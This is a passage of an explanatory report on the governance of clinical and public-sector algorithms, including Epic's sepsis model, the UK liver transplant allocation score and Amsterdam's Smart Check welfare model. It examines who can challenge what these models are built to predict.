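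Even so, about seven of every eight patients flagged at Michigan did not have sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases using Emory's threshold. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital. The study measured how well the model predicted sepsis and did not test whether using it reduced deaths.

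The researchers' own definition of sepsis still relies partly on what doctors do. A patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture of a body fluid and gives at least two doses of antibiotics. If nobody suspects an infection, the patient counts as not having had sepsis, and a correct alert about that patient counts as a false alarm. This definition is standard, and the records may not support a better one. But an early warning system would be most valuable if it found patients whom everyone else had missed, and this test can't measure that.

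#### What the hospitals could and couldn't do

The pause at Michigan was temporary. Wong and colleagues report that all four health systems used the original model for live alerts until they introduced the new one, which Michigan did in November 2024. So at some point after April 2020 the hospital turned the old alerts back on, although its own researchers had found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Neither paper explains the decision, but there may have been good reasons for it. A poor alert might be better than none, and the hospital may have changed the threshold or the way nurses responded.

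The Michigan hospital could only turn the alerts off or change the score that triggered them. It couldn't change what the model predicted, because the model belonged to Epic. Any repair to the objective had to wait until Epic produced another version in 2022.

Even then, the repair reached hospitals slowly. In August 2025, three years after the redesign, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Someone at each of those organisations could decide to switch. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the Epic model and the cost-based care management algorithm as two examples of an "accountability vacuum", in which it isn't clear who is responsible for buying, checking and correcting a clinical AI system. That description fits, because Epic could say that hospitals choose which version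 to run, and hospitals could say that they rely on Epic to build a sound model.

### Seats for nurses and patients

Nurses at Michigan were the first to report that something was wrong, yet nurses hold few of the seats in the arrangements that have been made public. Two of the 14 members on Duke's list are nurses, one the health system's chief nursing information officer and the other a professor of nursing. Both probably know far more about AI than most nurses do, but neither title suggests someone who answers alerts on a ward. AHA says that CommonSpirit's committee has clinical members, but not how many are nurses. There doesn't seem to be a national figure for nurses' share of these seats.

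National guidance has overlooked nurses as well. The National Academy of Medicine's 2025 code of conduct for health AI calls for oversight teams of clinicians, data scientists, ethicists and patient representatives. In *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026) point out that the code never explicitly mentions nurses, the largest group in the healthcare workforce. They argue that general words like "clinicians" and "workforce" risk obscuring nurses' particular contribution. They want hospitals to name nursing leaders and patient or family representatives in the committee's charter, specify who has the right to decide what, and give nurses paid time to attend. Both nurses on Duke's committee co-wrote the paper, so they are writing from experience and also arguing for their own profession.

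Cary and colleagues' best argument concerns labels. Nurses enter much of the data that models learn from, so they know which entries are reliable and which ones people fill in at the end of a shift, something a data scientist would struggle to learn from the database. They are less convincing when they present the Epic model as a case of the harm that can follow when frontline realities aren't represented. The validation study showed that the model was inaccurate, but nobody knows whether nurses on a design team would have prevented that. Cary and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have measured how much nurses add to the design of these tools.

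*Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) interviews the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, who worries that companies treat physicians as the clinical experts and forget about nurses. He says a hospital redesigning its emergency department needs both a nurse who specializes in informatics, who understands the software, and a triage nurse, who knows what happens when an alert arrives in the middle of an assessment. Duke's committee has a nursing informatics specialist. Stanford's vaccine list suggests why bedside nurses matter too, since people who were away from the wards seem to have missed what was obvious to those working on them.

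Patients are even less represented. The articles that Hussein and colleagues reviewed generally recommended including them, along with data scientists, developers, clinicians, ethicists and lawyers. No patient appears on Duke's list, and AHA doesn't mention any at CommonSpirit.

A seat on a committee also doesn't guarantee influence. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) reviewed projects that involved clinical staff in building or testing AI tools. Some groups took part much more than others. The published reports were often so selective that the reviewers couldn't tell how long staff had been involved or whether they had changed anything. A hospital that wants to know whether its nurses have influence could start by recording their objections and what the committee does about each one.

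### Testing and oversight after launch

The AHA says that most health systems now have some form of AI governance, though many could be better at blocking bad decisions. Hussein and colleagues cite interviews at academic medical centres that found three types of arrangement: well-defined, emerging and "interpersonal". The last type depends more on personal relationships than on formal rules, so who hears an objection presumably depends on whom the person raising it knows.

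Most US hospitals use predictive models, but only about two-thirds check them for accuracy and half check them for bias, according to the same review. These figures don't directly measure scrutiny of objectives, but a hospital that has never compared a model's scores with its own patients is unlikely to have examined the label. Most published frameworks are written for large academic centres with their own data scientists, which is a problem for small hospitals. Hussein and colleagues respond with a five-level scale, so that a hospital with few resources can aim for a realistic level.

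A committee can't assume from a regulator's clearance certificate that anyone has compared an AI device's label with its purpose. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked at every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions.

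There is little evidence about what happens once clinical AI tools are in use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases and found 18 qualifying studies of clinical AI after development. Few of them followed a live system, and those few were mostly in radiology and in rich countries. Monitoring was more useful where the people doing it had a set way to get problems corrected. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a companion review of 25 earlier reviews by the same group, found that nearly everyone recommends monitoring but there is little agreement on how bad a result has to be before someone acts.

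*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil doesn't name the review, so it is hard to check its selection criteria or its definition of formal oversight. The title also claims more than the finding supports. Researchers usually write up a model around the time it launches, so a hospital may have later oversight that the paper doesn't mention. Duke and WellSpan both say that people keep reviewing their tools in use. Still, the finding plausibly describes what most projects plan for, and it fits with what El Arab and colleagues found.

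Very small-scale British evidence points the same way. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) used a checklist to assess, in retrospect, how prepared two National Health Service AI deployments had been on the day they went live. Paperwork on data protection and purchasing was relatively complete, but local testing, staff readiness, and rules for monitoring or stopping the tool were less so. It also wasn't always clear whom clinicians should go to when they disagreed with the AI. As with CommonSpirit's scribe, data questions had received the most attention.

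Many hospitals rely on individual clinicians to catch problems as they work. A critique in BMJ (2026) said this approach rests on a "fragile assumption" that people already at the limits of their time can also supervise an algorithm. *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, from the Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program, summarises a commentary by three researchers from Duke and the Dutch hospital Erasmus MC on what real oversight would take. It says clinicians need to know how the system works, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice. To contest a system's objective, their knowledge of how it works has to include the label it was trained to predict. Without being told anything about the model, Michigan's nurses could count its alerts, but they couldn't have known that it was learning from antibiotic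 orders.

#### Accreditation and planned shutdowns

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has worked with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group, on guidance for hospitals that use AI. As Hussein and colleagues summarise it, hospitals should have a multidisciplinary governance team, match scrutiny to risk, protect patients' data, tell patients about AI and keep monitoring tools for bias. The guidance is voluntary, but it carries some weight because hospitals are used to reorganising themselves around what The Joint Commission expects. A hospital could follow all of it without asking why a model was designed to predict one outcome rather than another, unless the people assessing risk raised the question.

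Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that Parkview Health and others now also design a tool's shutdown before launching the tool. This should make it easier to challenge a tool's objective, even if nobody intended that. Once a ward has organised its work around an alert, removing the alert means finding another way to do the same job, which gives managers a reason to keep a bad alert. If the hospital has already decided what staff will do without it, the committee can consider an objection on its merits.

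Hospitals will probably base the decision to shut a model down on measures they can track automatically, such as a fall in accuracy or a jump in alerts. Those measures would have detected the change at Michigan in April 2020, but not the original model's reliance on antibiotic orders, which had been there since launch and caused no sudden change. A wrong objective tends to produce steady numbers, so a shutdown plan needs to let a person trigger a review by explaining what is wrong, even when every measure looks normal.

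### Do committees slow down useful tools?

Reviews take time, and delay can harm patients. Kaiser's ward alerts were followed by a 16% lower risk of death within 30 days, so a committee that held up a similar program for six months could leave patients at greater risk. Barchi wishes CommonSpirit's trafficking tool could reach more hospitals faster. CommonSpirit's dashboard also shows that 120 people died in hospital parking lots and garages in North America the previous year. Barchi's point is that risk is everywhere in healthcare and AI shouldn't be treated as uniquely dangerous.

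Hussein and colleagues reply that good governance need not slow adoption and may speed it up by helping staff trust the tools. That is possible, but their review doesn't measure it. Neither Intermountain's 30-day target nor CommonSpirit's 17 refusals shows how many patients were better or worse off because of the process.

A rough calculation can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose a share *q* of proposed tools have a wrong objective and the committee catches a fraction *c* of those. A good tool brings a benefit *b* each month, and a tool with a wrong objective does harm *h* each month for *T* months until someone withdraws it. The review delays every tool by *m* months. Counting only wrong objectives, the review is worth the delay if

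*q* × *c* × *h* × *T* > (1 − *q*) × *b* × *m*.

As an invented example, suppose 10% of tools have a wrong objective, the committee catches 30% of those, and each would otherwise run for two years. With a one-month review, the left side is 0.72*h* and the right side is 0.9*b*, so the review is worthwhile if a bad tool does at least 1.25 times as much harm as a good tool does good. With a six-month review, the harm has to be at least 7.5 times the good. Intermountain's 30-day target looks sensible on these numbers, if the team can still catch as many bad tools in that time.

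The result changes a lot with *T*, and real cases suggest that two years is too short. The care management algorithm had been running for at least six years when researchers published its flaw, and some hospitals were still using the original Epic model seven years after its release. If a wrong objective would last seven years, even a six-month review does more good than harm once the harm from a bad tool is a little over twice the benefit from a good one.

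A committee can also reduce *T* without delaying any tool. Suppose it reviews each tool six months after launch, with the power to withdraw it, and catches the same 30% of wrong objectives. It then prevents 18 months of harm instead of 24, three-quarters of the benefit of a review before launch. It might catch more, because by then nurses and doctors have seen what the tool does with real patients. This wouldn't be acceptable for a tool that could kill someone in its first week, but it may be the better arrangement for a score that decides who gets a phone call from a care manager.

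If the committee never asks about the objective, *c* is zero. The review may still be worthwhile for catching privacy problems and inaccurate models, but it takes time and doesn't prevent wrong objectives. Speeding it up would save time, but adding a clinician who asks what the label leaves out would help more.

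## The UK liver allocation score: clinicians with authority over the formula

The UK's liver transplant doctors have had far more control over the formula that ranks their patients than hospitals have over models they buy from vendors, which they can usually only accept or switch off. The doctors helped choose the formula's objective, they hold the votes on the group that proposes changes, and they have had it altered twice since its launch in 2018. Their case is therefore the closest available test of what domain experts do with real authority. They noticed that the formula was passing over people with liver cancer and got it changed, though this took almost three years. They were slower to question its five-year time span, which patients and other researchers criticised.

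The formula is a set of statistical equations with fixed weights that stays the same until people change it. It is not a learning system, but somebody still had to decide what it should maximise, and over what period.

### How the score works

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) is the public body that manages organ donation in the UK. On 20 March 2018 it began ranking most adults on the liver waiting list by a Transplant Benefit Score, which a computer works out afresh for each donated liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper on methods, defines it as

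score = *M*₂ − *M*₁,

where *M*₂ is the patient's predicted survival over the next five years with this particular liver, and *M*₁ is their predicted survival over the same five years if they stay on the waiting list. Neither can exceed five years, or 1,826 days. NHSBT offers the liver to the compatible patient with the highest score, and the patient's surgeon can decline it.

For the 2018 version, statisticians estimated the weights in *M*₁ from 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012, and those in *M*₂ from 3,484 transplants in the same years. People with liver cancer have separate equations. The inputs include age, blood test results and, for *M*₂, facts about the donor.

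The statisticians avoided a bias similar to the asthma problem in the pneumonia data. In those years, livers generally went to the patients in greatest need, so transplants tended to remove patients from the waiting-list data just when they were most likely to die. Treating them as ordinary dropouts would have made waiting look safer than it was. To correct for this, the statisticians estimated how likely each patient was to get a transplant and gave more weight to patients who were still waiting but resembled those who had received one.

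The score isn't used for every patient or every liver. Patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching from a liver disease, are ranked by waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. These livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

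### What a five-year limit leaves out

In 2024 Attia, Webb and colleagues, a team led from Edinburgh, published *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, which modelled how the score treats people of different ages. Their median predictions, in days, were:

| Age of patient | Survival with a transplant | Survival without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or over | 1,599 | 263 | 1,336 |
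| 25 to 49 | 1,573 | 861 | 712 |

The older group gains nearly twice as much, though the difference between two medians is only a rough guide to a typical score. Almost all of that advantage comes from the third column. With a transplant, both groups are predicted to live for most of the five years the formula counts. It leaves out any later years, even though a 30-year-old might live for decades with a new liver.

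An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Lives without a transplant | Lives with a transplant | Gain counted over 5 years | Gain counted over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 65 | 1 year | 7 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Patient aged 35 | 3 years | More than 10 years | 2 years | 7 years |

The liver goes to the 65-year-old under a five-year limit but to the 35-year-old under a ten-year limit, even though neither patient has changed. Testing the score's accuracy can't show which limit to use.

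A longer limit isn't obviously fairer. Counting every future year would push older people down the list, and many would object that a 65-year-old who will die within a year has a more urgent claim. Predictions over a longer period are also harder to make. Setting the limit is therefore a moral choice, but it also depends on how far ahead the records allow predictions.

The formula may also be inaccurate. Attia and colleagues found that the predicted benefit for older patients, even some not ill enough to qualify for the UK waiting list, was greater than for many younger patients with severe disease. If the formula ranks people who don't yet qualify above people who are gravely ill, its survival predictions are probably wrong for some patients. One likely reason is that few patients are still on the list after two years, because by then most have had a transplant, died or left it. A prediction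 of 861 days without a transplant therefore depends partly on a period with little data.

### Who decides what the formula is for

The objective predates the launch. In November 2013, NHSBT's liver specialists set up a working unit to compare ways of offering livers and recommend the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later the unit chose transplant benefit, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

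In 2025 the British Liver Trust, a charity, explained to patients the two main alternatives to allocating livers by benefit. A scheme based on need offers each liver to the person most likely to die without it, while one based on utility offers it to the person likely to live longest after the transplant. Benefit is a compromise between the two, and the charity points out that a different person would get the liver under each goal. Most countries use need, which is easier to understand and predict, though the sickest patients may not live as long with the new liver.

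NHS Blood and Transplant's (NHSBT's) Liver Advisory Group has the most say over the formula. *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives places to two clinicians from each transplant centre, but only one vote per centre. The seven centres and one representative for children have eight votes in total. If the members can't reach a consensus, a majority vote is binding, and the chair votes only to break a tie. NHSBT's statistician is a member without a vote, so the clinicians decide with advice from a technical expert, the reverse of a lone clinician's position among technical reviewers.

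The arrangement gives little power to any one clinician. A doctor who thinks the objective is wrong has to persuade their own centre and then at least three others, plus the chair. A separate monitoring committee of liver doctors follows the scheme's results and reports problems.

Patients had less authority than clinicians. They could attend a patient group that met at least once a year. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Liver Patient Group* allows group members to ask for information, raise concerns and comment on policies, but not to vote on them. Under the same document, each advisory group was to have two lay members. Manas (2025) reports in *Medical Director Bulletin* that by late 2025 NHSBT had gone further, recruiting "patient partners" and changing the rules so that meetings are valid only if these partners are present. In principle, the partners could now delay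 a decision by staying away, which is crude but gives patients more power than they had before.

Formally, the Liver Advisory Group only advises NHSBT. It writes the allocation policy for NHSBT, and another NHSBT group approves the policy. The British Liver Trust told patients that final decisions after the 2025 review would rest with NHSBT's medical director and senior managers. In practice, NHSBT adopted the formula the doctors recommended and later made changes they asked for. The doctors have real authority over the formula, but it depends on NHSBT carrying out their decisions.

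### How the doctors found and fixed the cancer problem

The scheme's first recorded fault was a software mistake. When NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) introduced new systems for offering kidneys and pancreases on 11 September 2019, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme too. The change altered how many patients came up for named offers, which are offers of a liver to one particular person. NHSBT removed it eight days later, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The correction needed no debate because the software had departed from what everyone intended.

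The monitoring committee saw that patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a common liver cancer, were getting few named offers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) records that the Liver Advisory Group agreed in November 2019 to review these patients' access to transplants. The doctors could see the problem because somebody regularly counted offers by disease and showed them the totals. Few hospital staff who use AI tools can expect to get similar information.

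A new working unit of six liver specialists and two statisticians re-estimated the formula using data from more recent patients. By May 2020 its members thought the new scores matched clinical opinion for cancer patients but not for everyone else. The problem was in *M*₁, where predicted survival on the waiting list varied greatly depending on which year's patients the statisticians used as the baseline, and there was little data after two years to show which was right.

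The unit then ran 14 simulations. Each took 559 donors and 1,194 patients from the year beginning April 2018 and reallocated the livers under a different version of the formula. Of the patients, 21% had liver cancer. The table gives the main results from the unit's paper, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021).

| Version | Deaths, or removals because of worsening health | Livers for which a cancer patient came first | Estimated years of life for all patients |
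|---|---|---|---|
| What happened that year | 61 | 12% | n/a |
| Formula from 2018 | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Preferred version using real survival data | 47 | 18% | 3,826 |
| Version the unit recommended | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

The order in which the unit ruled versions out is revealing. It first rejected any that put cancer patients at the top for less than 10% of livers, and any that put them there more often than their 21% share of the list. Only then did it compare deaths and years of life. The version it recommended had about 200 fewer years of life than the 2018 formula, a loss of 5%, and one fewer death. (The estimate of life-years depends on uncertain survival curves, so the true loss could be larger or smaller.)

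The unit was supposed to update the formula's estimates, but it was also deciding what the formula was for. If the only aim had been to maximise years of life, the 2018 version would have been better than the recommended one. The specialists evidently believed that a fair scheme must give cancer patients a reasonable share of livers, and they chose the weights accordingly. I think most people would find this defensible, but it means that changing the coefficients can change the formula's purpose without that change appearing in its official definition, *M*₂ − *M*₁.

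The unit also replaced the survival curves. For patients without cancer, it took published short-term death rates for a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease and applied them day after day for five years. For cancer patients, it used published survival figures for people who had seemed suitable for a transplant but never got one. The specialists found these simulated curves more believable than those from UK records.

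It was sensible for the experts to choose a curve that fit their experience, given how little evidence the records held. But a curve chosen that way can do little to correct their mistakes, and hardly any patients wait on the list long enough to test whether it is wrong.

The results paper also warned the group that fewer livers would go to younger patients under the recommended version. In the simulation, 131 people aged 17 to 49 received one, compared with 156 in reality, while the number going to people aged 60 or over rose from 213 to 252. The paper attributed this to cancer patients being older on average and treated it as a consequence of fairer access for them. So the group's members had the age figures in November 2021, before NHSBT put the new estimates into use on 4 October 2022.

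### The dispute becomes public

In March 2023, The Lancet published a letter by Attia, Rowe and colleagues titled *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, with a subtitle about the importance of transparency. The journal then published a reply defending the score, and the critics answered it in July.

One of the critics, Ian Rowe, a liver specialist in Leeds, had served on the working unit that prepared the 2022 update. The unit reported a single view, so outsiders can't tell whether he objected at the time. Either way, serving on the unit didn't resolve his concerns, and he published them in a journal where people outside the unit could read them.

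On 23 May 2023, seven and a half months after the update, NHSBT set to zero the formula's weight for whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. The doctors had this input removed after discussions in the monitoring committee and a core group of the Liver Advisory Group. It was statistically significant, which was the working unit's 2021 criterion for keeping an input. The group could evidently get a single input switched off fairly quickly.

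In April 2025, seven patient organisations raised different concerns in a joint response to NHSBT, published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in a person's twenties or thirties. The organisations said that looking only five years ahead underestimates the benefit to younger people. The designers had chosen that limit because they lacked longer-term data, but the organisations thought there was now enough to look further ahead. They also asked NHSBT to review the weight given to age and to have the calculation peer reviewed.

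Their other main complaint was about quality of life, which the score does not measure. One patient, who was 39 at the time of the transplant, had waited over three years and was too ill to work by the second. The patient said, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another, who got a liver at 27, had made a secret plan for suicide. A formula that counts only days alive gives these years on the list the same value as healthy ones. Because a long predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, the formula also counts against people who are suffering badly but unlikely to die soon.

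Liver doctors hear such accounts in their clinics, so they must have known about the suffering. They had set out to reduce deaths and lengthen lives, and they judged the formula by those aims, but the patients wanted a different aim.

### The case for the score

The scheme's defenders have good evidence. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, compared patients before and after the launch. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly. Patients survived longer from the day they joined the list, and survival after a transplant did not worsen. These were NHSBT's main aims for the scheme, and patients accepted in their joint response that fewer people were dying while waiting.

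It is less clear how much of this the formula itself achieved. Before 2018, each liver went first to a transplant centre in the donor's region, whose doctors picked a patient according to need. The new scheme introduced the score and national sharing together. Sharing alone may have saved some lives, because a very sick patient in Leeds could now get a liver from London.

The later figures are also more mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The worse years make the early success weaker evidence that the score works, but they don't prove that it stopped working, because the pandemic disrupted transplants for part of that time.

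Most of the people who assessed the scheme had helped to build or run it. The four lead authors were two NHSBT statisticians, Alex Gimson, who had chaired an earlier working unit on allocation, and Doug Thorburn, who had chaired the Liver Advisory Group. The group's core members also signed the paper. They all had the best access to the data and probably understood it best, and their main results concern deaths, which are hard to misreport. But they tested the scheme against the objectives they had set for it, and their study covered only the first two years, so it couldn't detect any years of life that younger patients lose in the 2030s.

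### The 2025 review

NHSBT began a formal review of the whole scheme, surveyed patients and families, and presented draft recommendations in September 2025 at two online meetings, one for patient charities and one for patients, families and the public. The draft proposed considerably more than another update of the weights. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to it dated 29 September, refers to recommendations to:

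- refine the scheme's objectives
- calculate need using quality of life and more clinical factors, since the risk of death alone doesn't capture it
- stop using age as an unadjusted variable
- let patients appeal against their priority
- bring cancer patients and those with variant syndromes into one system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses
- provide a tool for calculating scores, and make the formula easier to change.

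The institution itself finally took up a challenge to the formula's objective, seven years after the launch. The review's recommendations on age and quality of life closely match what the patient organisations had asked for in April. That doesn't prove that the patients caused them, because Attia and colleagues had criticised the age weighting a year earlier and the review also consulted clinicians. But the formula's designers seem unlikely to have reached these recommendations by refining their own equations.

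NHSBT publicly thanked Thorburn and the review committee for the work. Thorburn had helped produce the 2022 update and had defended the scheme in print only the year before, yet the review he was involved in recommended large changes to the formula. Perhaps people who know a system well can change their minds about it when they have to listen to everyone else, although an outsider might have reached the same conclusion sooner.

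Measuring quality of life will be difficult. The draft acknowledged a lack of validated tools, and any questionnaire that affects who gets a liver gives patients and their doctors a reason to exaggerate. Giving weight to need is also a problem, because the sickest patients may gain less from a transplant. The review offers a better account of what the scheme should value, but nobody yet knows whether the new formula will save as many lives as the old one.

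By the end of 2025 the review was complete. NHSBT chose Rowe, the critic from Leeds, to lead the implementation with Lisa Mumford, its head of organ donation and transplantation studies. Its statisticians were still working out how the recommendations would affect patients, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). There doesn't seem to have been an announcement since then that a new liver formula is in use.

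### Between deciding and doing

The draft's most worrying finding, as reported by PSC Support, was that adjustments agreed by the Liver Advisory Group and its working units had gone unimplemented for more than five years. These were separate from the new estimates of 2022 and the inpatient weight of 2023, which did take effect.

Even the repair for cancer patients was slow, with almost three years between the decision to review their access and the new estimates. The last eleven months came after the unit had made its recommendation. In the three years from March 2019, 493 adults with liver cancer joined the waiting list. Many would have received a liver anyway, some through their local centre, but all of them were waiting while the doctors in charge suspected that the formula treated people like them unfairly.

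The pandemic and unexpected statistical results explain part of the delay. Named offers were suspended from March to July 2020, and four centres temporarily stopped adult transplants the following winter. The statistical results took months to investigate.

The longer delays probably come from how NHSBT divides up the work. The Liver Advisory Group can agree a change, but its budget is for things like travel, meetings and working parties, and NHSBT is responsible for software. Changing the weights, or setting one to zero, leaves the structure of the formula alone, but adding an input requires seven hospitals to collect it and the national system to store it, use it and pass tests. The mistake of September 2019 had shown the risk of introducing a change without testing. The liver doctors also had to compete for the attention of NHSBT's statisticians, who were supporting a large project to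 digitise the offering of every organ. PSC Support asked for the redesign to have proper resources, including "fit-for-purpose IT systems", which suggests that it saw the same obstacle.

NHSBT can move faster, at least in the final step, once it has decided to act and has the system ready. On 2 December 2026 it announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors, starting the following week. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children had been waiting five times longer than adults, and that doctors and families had pressed for the change. The comparison is limited because moving children up a queue is simpler than rewriting a survival model, and the pressure may have lasted for years before the announcement.

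People who design committees focus mostly on voting rules and membership, and the liver doctors were well placed on both. But they didn't control the people and money needed to carry out their decisions. A right to rewrite the objective is much less useful without a deadline and someone assigned to build the replacement.

### Was it a fair way to ration livers?

When there aren't enough livers, reasonable people will disagree about who should get one. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, argued that in such cases we should ask whether the process for deciding is fair. Their standard for a fair process, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions. The decision-makers must publish their decisions and the reasons for them. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources. There must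 be a way to appeal decisions and to revise them in light of new evidence. And someone must enforce the other three conditions.

NHSBT discloses more about the score than is published about most AI systems. It posts the advisory group's papers online, including the equations' inputs and the 14 simulations. But a patient would need training in statistics to follow them, and the simpler explanations can mislead. The British Liver Trust told patients that the score compares their chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant, but it compares their predicted survival times. If, without a transplant, one patient would certainly die next month and another in four years, both have no chance of being alive in five years. Yet their predicted survival differs by almost four years, and so would their scores. The calculator that the review recommended would let patients see this.

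Saving lives and adding years are relevant reasons, but the five-year limit is harder to justify. A lack of data was a fair reason for the limit in 2014, but that reason gets weaker as the records grow. By the time of the review, people who had received livers between 2006 and 2012 had been followed for more than a decade, so NHSBT could have estimated survival after a transplant over a longer period, though it would still have had to guess at survival without one.

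Since 2011, UK doctors have been able to ask a National Appeals Panel to admit a patient who doesn't meet the criteria for the liver transplant waiting list. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, but the centre making the request can't take part. An appeal needs four votes to succeed. Between 2011 and 2020, the panel approved 128 of 149 appeals (86%). Of the adults who then received transplants, 90% were alive five years later.

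This is a good system of case overrides, but it covers only who may join the list. Once the panel admits someone, the usual rules determine their place on it. Of the 118 adults the panel approved, 23 never had a transplant, including ten who had become too ill. Patients can't appeal to the panel themselves, and a patient already on the list who thinks the score undervalues them has had no comparable way to challenge it. PSC Support said that people facing long waits were anxious and frustrated that they couldn't understand or query their priority, and it wanted the new appeals process introduced immediately.

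Some doctors helped patients whom the national score had kept waiting by giving them livers that local centres allocate themselves. PSC Support describes these livers as a lifeline for some PSC patients, and asked NHSBT to keep the arrangement until a new formula had been shown to be fair. Like the child protection workers' overrides, the arrangement helped individuals but made the national formula look less harmful than it was.

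NHSBT has a written procedure for dealing with transplant centres that depart from the allocation policy, but the advisory group has no similar power over NHSBT when an agreed change goes unmade for five years. Its members can raise the matter at the next meeting, and the group is required to meet only twice a year.

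## Public authorities: citizen panels, ethics committees and elected officials

The liver doctors could vote on their own formula, but public authorities often ask affected people and outside experts only for advice and then decide without them. In March 2022, a panel that included benefit recipients told Amsterdam to drop a model for detecting incorrect welfare applications. The city removed some of the model's inputs and continued with the project for another twenty months, until a pilot went badly. An English police force has followed its ethics committee's advice more often, but that advice has mostly concerned data and accuracy rather than the systems' purpose.

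### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker reads the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to do the caseworker's screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

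The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, and sent applications with a risk score above 0.56 to investigators. The developers chose a readable type of model so that staff could see which inputs had raised a score.

The objective was to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", based on what city employees had concluded in past cases. The city admitted that this labelling was subjective, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The past cases covered only people whom somebody had already decided to investigate. More than half of them were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data can reproduce the caseworkers' habits and greatly overestimate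 how many applications are worth investigating.

### The advice to stop

The Participation Council was an advisory body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups. It could comment on the city's welfare policies whether or not the city asked. The developers presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021 and answered its questions, but the council remained unconvinced after two more meetings.

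In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. The city's account of the project on Openresearch.amsterdam lists three concerns. The council thought it discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of risk. It also objected to processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities and to using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The second concern rested on a figure in the council's letter, that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city would therefore profile 1,000 people to find about 30. Caseworkers already read all 1,000 applications, but they look at what each applicant has submitted, while the model also judges applicants by how investigations of other people turned out.

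The developers removed age and other inputs that might discriminate, and took more care to justify their use of personal data, but they kept the aim that the council had challenged. The council then stopped working with them. Openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the project, which is fair for the inputs but overstates its influence on the main question of whether to go ahead.

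Other advisers approved Smart Check, including the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported it, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may be right, but if the members objected to scoring applicants at all, improving the score would not have resolved their objection.

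Two months after the council's letter, the first test showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, although nationality was not an input. The city also tested its caseworkers, which is unusual. They showed the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

The developers then changed the weight of each past case in training. This nearly closed the gap by nationality, though Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. In internal tests, the new version was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city told the public that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

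Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had been advising the city informally. He wrote to officials that equal treatment of migrants overall could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postal codes. He objected more fundamentally to judging people by data about past behaviour at all, but officials went ahead with the pilot.

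### Two accounts of the pilot

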